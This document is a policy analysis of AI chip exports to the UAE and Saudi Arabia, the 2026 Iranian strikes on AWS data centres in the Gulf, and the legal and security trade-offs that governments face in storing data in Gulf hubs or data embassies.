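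Saudi Arabia has kept Huawei in its telecoms network. HUMAIN's unpublished licence conditions may bar Chinese equipment from its data centres, but the Kingdom as a whole has not broken with Chinese suppliers as G42 did.

Giving up Huawei probably helped the UAE earn its exemption, but the evidence is mixed, and Saudi Arabia could not count on the same treatment just by removing Huawei. In November 2025 G42 and HUMAIN received approval for the same number of chips, even though their countries had taken different positions on Huawei. The July 2026 rule gives other reasons for favouring the UAE, namely its military partnership with the United States, its help against Iran, its investments in America and its own export controls.

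### The argument over the deals

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the case for exports at an investment forum in Riyadh in May 2025. He argued that the United States would win the AI race by having the most partners, and that friendly countries should build on American technology until it became the standard. He compared this to the way Silicon Valley software companies become dominant when other firms build on their products. The argument has some merit, because engineers who have spent years writing software for Nvidia chips, and the companies that employ them, will not readily switch to Huawei chips.

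But customers will stay only if they trust the supply. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models gave every foreign customer a reason to look for alternatives, including Chinese ones. Washington also now reviews sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the GB300, to Chinese buyers case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This change makes it harder to explain to a Gulf government why it should avoid China.

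*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics of the July rule fear G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing, which would let China benefit from the UAE's chips without buying them. Smuggling is easier to police than remote rental, because the chips sit in racks that weigh more than a tonne and an inspector can count them. A count would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting the chips over the internet.

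American rules only partly restrict Chinese companies' use of the chips to train AI models. Since May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese company will use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training an ordinary commercial model might not require a licence, and a supplier may not know what a model will later be used for. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China could cover these cases, depending on its terms, which neither the UAE nor the US has published in full.

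Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied to the critics in July. He argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. Core42 and BIS both have an interest in defending the arrangement, so outside inspections or published audits would be more convincing than their assurances.

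A second worry is that computing power will move out of the United States. At five gigawatts, the campus would be the largest of its kind outside America, and the US government would have less control over it than over a site in Texas. The administration responds that the UAE has promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE reaffirmed this commitment. If the UAE met it in full, the United States would gain capacity as the Gulf did. However, the rule sets no amount or deadline, and grid connections can be slow even when funding is available.

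Critics also object to giving advanced AI to autocratic governments, and the July rule lets the UAE's armed forces receive AI chips without a licence. There is already evidence of Saudi surveillance abroad. Computer Weekly has reported on an order for the Kingdom to pay £3 million to a dissident in Britain whom it had targeted with Pegasus spyware. Supporters can reply that if the US refused, both governments would turn to Chinese suppliers, who would attach fewer conditions. That is reasonable if China can supply enough chips. But BIS's published case for the rule concerns defence, trade and diversion, and offers no safeguard against a government using AI on its own population.

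Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a different objection, about the Trump family's finances. BIS said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a firm linked to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The connection gives a future administration or Congress an easy reason to reopen the rule, though it does not prove that the investment influenced it.

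### Pax Silica and the Nvidia scandal

Washington has also been drawing Gulf states into Pax Silica, a wider group it launched in December 2025 to strengthen supply chains for chips, energy and critical minerals among friendly countries. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a common understanding on which AI technologies and infrastructure they need to protect. It proposes five working groups, including one on security hubs and one on supply chains. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) names Israel, the UAE and Qatar as the signatories from the region. Saudi Arabia did not sign, and its reasons are not public.

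The Pax Silica declaration does not grant export licences. Signing it may make a licence easier to get, since BIS considers foreign policy in its decisions, but HUMAIN obtained its 2025 approval before Pax Silica existed.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned three days before the signing. Trump had publicly defended him earlier that week, according to Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026). Huang had personally sold Gulf leaders on national AI infrastructure, and analysts told Cabral (2026), in *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game*, that AI diplomacy might become harder without him.

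Huang's resignation seems to have had little effect on supply so far. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and HUMAIN deals rest on agreements between governments, so his departure would slow them but not change their direction. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, with closer checks on how customers use the chips and fewer grand announcements. A week after the resignation, Nvidia had reported no changes to its deals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026).

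Congress may be a larger problem for the Gulf. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, responded to the scandal by urging Congress to pass several bills on chip exports, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wants controls in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would help catch smugglers, but it would not show whether someone using a chip in Abu Dhabi was in Dubai or Shanghai.

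## The 2026 strikes and US legal reach: who controls a data centre in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE. In its first notice, Amazon said only that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire, as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

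About 36 hours later, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site in Bahrain. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the statement, which describes structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, dates all three strikes to the morning of 1 March. AWS's own times are probably more reliable, with the first UAE strike at 4:30 in the afternoon, Dubai time, and the first sign of trouble in Bahrain the following morning.

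AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that one fire or power cut should not stop them all. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the zones in a region are still within 100 kilometres of each other. Accidents rarely hit two zones on the same day, but an attacker can target both. The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones, and many customers had planned for losing only one. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that three large Emirati banks had outages and that the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down.

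AWS urged customers to move to its data centres in the United States, Europe or Asia, but local rules required some government agencies, banks and hospitals to keep their data in the country. At the end of April the company expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had recovered by then, using backups or data they could still copy out.

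### What Iran claimed

Iran has claimed more attacks than Amazon has confirmed. In late March AWS acknowledged that the conflict had disrupted its Bahrain region again, but did not describe any damage (Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*). On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed strikes on Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*). Dubai denied the Oracle strike. Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company it did not name, and a source told the Financial Times that Amazon's operations had been damaged (cited in Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

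In July the Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. AWS reported no new damage, and BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* notes that the region was already offline. But independent satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. According to ICT Business, the conflict monitor ACLED recorded three strikes on them between 18 and 24 July. Iran therefore probably hit both sites, though satellite images cannot show how many servers survived. AWS's September notice also fits this account. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the company said the Bahrain damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services could withstand.

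The Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it hosts Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir. It is not publicly known whether any of that work ran in the damaged buildings. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew, and reports that the Guards told state media they had struck partly to find out what role the sites played.

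### What the strikes mean for a data embassy

A data embassy in one of these buildings would have had no special protection from the drones, because its immunity comes from a promise by the host state, not by Iran.

The fire at the first UAE site also gave local officials control over when the servers could run. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Estonia's treaty and the Saudi draft both allow entry in an emergency, and local officials would then decide when the servers could restart, regardless of which law governed the data on them.

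Sharing a building with a military customer adds to the danger. Under the Saudi draft, a hub can be a sealed section of a larger data centre, so a guest's land register could sit a few metres from servers that a foreign military uses. The laws of war protect civilian property, but a site that serves both civilians and an army can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI doubts that the March strikes would have met that test even if the sites had held military data. Cloud companies do not publish which customers' data is in which building, so an attacker may guess. A guest could insist on a building with no military customers, but it could not make an attacker believe that there were none.

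Even so, the strikes are good evidence for keeping a copy abroad, and a copy in the Gulf can be worth having even if it is more likely to be destroyed than the one at home. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of losing the land register it keeps at home and a 5% chance of losing a copy in the Gulf. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

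The calculation fails if one war could destroy both copies. A Bahraini ministry whose only backup was in the UAE would have been badly exposed in March, and much safer with a copy in Luxembourg. Agencies that had to keep all their data at home needed a legal way to store a copy abroad, which a data embassy offers. The strikes therefore strengthen the case for Gulf states to keep data in embassies abroad more than the case for them to host other countries' data.

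### Whether the attacks slowed the Gulf's plans

RUSI suggests three possible motives for the strikes: to make the Gulf look unsafe for investment, to damage or learn about military systems, and to disrupt daily life. Mohammed Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran failed at the first. In his view, the Gulf's capital, energy and location are as attractive as before. Gulf state funds can wait decades for a return, and they often pay for the buildings, which reduces the risk to American companies.

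The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, since RUSI also accepts that the Gulf's main attractions have survived. Soliman is more optimistic about defence. He reports that about 95% of the 7,409 missiles and drones Iran launched up to 6 May were stopped by air defences or missed. But 403 got through, and hits on two buildings had been enough to disable two of AWS's three UAE zones. He wrote in May, before the July strikes and before AWS gave up on restoring some customers' data.

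Investment has mostly continued. In May, EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* put planned data centres at $46.1 billion in the UAE and $35.3 billion in Saudi Arabia, and described investors as recalibrating. In November, OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, while funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in its next financing round (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). This is decent evidence that American companies still want Gulf customers and money, but weaker evidence that they are happy to put more machines within range of Iran.

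Building data centres in the Gulf now costs more. Ordinary commercial insurance usually excludes war, so operators need separate cover. Arab News reports that security measures should add 15–20% to the capital cost of new Gulf data centres, or $4.5–6 billion for a one-gigawatt site costing $30 billion. If power costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in Britain and 20% less in Saudi Arabia, a site that size running constantly at full power would save about $350 million a year by being in Saudi Arabia. Those savings would take 13 to 17 years to cover the extra capital cost, and the operator would have to replace its chips long before then. Cheap power alone no longer justifies building in the Gulf, though fast construction and state capital may.

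The UAE has also changed its building plans. Besides spreading the later phases of its five-gigawatt campus across the country, officials are considering underground halls, mountain sites for the most sensitive data, and drone interceptors, according to The Straits Times. The first phase is going ahead with some added protection. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has already targeted. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the site and showed its location on a map.

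Soliman was right that the Gulf would keep building. RUSI was right that Iran could make it more expensive.

### How a US court could reach a Saudi hub

American courts can reach data in the Gulf through the companies that hold it. In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are.

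Suppose Kenya stores its land register in a Virtual Hub near Riyadh. The provider is a Saudi company, as the draft law requires, but its parent is an American cloud company. Prosecutors in New York are investigating a money launderer who bought property in Nairobi, and they want the register. The case might go like this:

1. The prosecutors ask a US judge for a warrant. To get the contents of stored files, they generally have to show probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.
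2. They serve the warrant on the American parent. If it can retrieve the data from its Saudi subsidiary, it has to do so. Setting up a separate Saudi company helps only if the parent really has no control over the data.
3. The judge may forbid the company to tell Kenya about the warrant.
4. The company can ask the US court to cancel or narrow the warrant because it conflicts with foreign law. The Act creates a special procedure for this, but only for conflicts with the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Without one, the company has to rely on an older doctrine called comity, under which the judge weighs American interests against the foreign state's.

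If Kenya found out about the American warrant, its courts could order the company not to disclose the register. Under the Saudi draft, Saudi authorities would help enforce that order once it was final, but neither a Kenyan nor a Saudi judge could cancel the warrant. The company would face two conflicting orders, and would probably obey the one from the country where it has its headquarters and most of its assets. Kenya could also argue in the US court that the register belongs to a sovereign state, though that argument is harder to make when the warrant is addressed to a company.

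The CLOUD Act does not let American agents enter the hub or give prosecutors a general right to browse a foreign government's files. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers surveillance of foreign governments and does not require evidence of a crime, so the CLOUD Act's safeguards should give little comfort to a government worried about spying.

Encryption would protect Kenya better than an objection in court. If Kenya encrypted the register before uploading it and kept the only keys, the company could hand over the register only in unreadable form. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. Records of who logged in and when might still be readable. Kenya would also have to keep a copy of the keys somewhere safe from whatever might destroy the original register, or it could not decrypt the backup when it needed it.

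This works well for a backup, but an AI model normally has to process readable data. Some chips can decrypt data inside a protected area that the operator cannot easily inspect. That reduces the need to trust the cloud company, but the customer then has to trust the chip's designer, which is usually American too.

### What questions to an AI system reveal

A government's questions to an AI system can be as sensitive as its records. Suppose a country's currency is pegged to the dollar, and its finance ministry asks the system 40 times in a week how quickly a devaluation would raise food prices. Even if every official document is encrypted, anyone who reads the logs can guess that the ministry is planning to devalue, and a speculator could profit by betting against the currency.

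*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* makes this point about companies as well as ministries. A national oil company that uses a foreign-run AI service to plan its trades reveals its production forecasts and hedging strategy. US courts can order an American operator to produce any logs it keeps, including those on servers in the Gulf, so requiring a company to store its records locally does not solve this problem.

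A customer can ask the operator to delete logs immediately, but it has to trust the operator to do so, and a court could order the operator to keep them. Running the model on machines that the government controls is safer, and France requires this in its military agreement with the French AI company Mistral. A government that rents from a Gulf hub because it has no AI data centre of its own may be unable to do this for large models, but it could use a smaller model at home for its most sensitive questions.

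### Sovereignty washing

Nighat, writing in the journal Internet Policy Review in August 2026, asks whether data embassies are a form of "sovereignty washing", in which a government gets legal control on paper while foreign companies keep control in practice. Saudi Arabia's hubs would run on American chips, cloud platforms and software. Even Estonia's data embassy relied on Microsoft, Dell EMC and other private firms. Nighat's main worry is that a data embassy could work just well enough for governments to stop asking who controls the technology.

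The criticism is right about cloud operators but less persuasive about equipment suppliers. A company that runs a server can read unencrypted files on it or switch it off, but a supplier that has no access to the server after selling it cannot hand over the files. Estonia's suppliers have no such access, while a ministry that rents a complete AI service from an American operator in Riyadh depends on that operator every day.

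Nighat also argues that poorer countries would struggle to copy Estonia, which had spent decades putting its public services online and had EU law to support its agreement with Luxembourg. This is a serious objection to an expensive data embassy programme, but a weaker one to storing an encrypted copy of a land register, as long as the country already has a digital register.

The best reply is that most countries cannot be fully independent, so the useful comparison is between dependence with some safeguards and having no capacity at all. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes Gulf strategies as attempts to manage several kinds of dependence. The UAE, for example, accepted American conditions on G42 but also invested in Mistral. The March strikes partly support this reply. AWS customers could recover because the company had data centres on other continents, which a purely national provider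 might not have had.

But managed dependence works better for the host countries than for their guests. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a possible future in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly while the Gulf relies on American technology. The relationship would be unequal, but each side would have something to withhold. A small country renting part of a hub has much less to bargain with, so it should keep its own encryption keys, a second copy of its data elsewhere and a tested way to switch providers.
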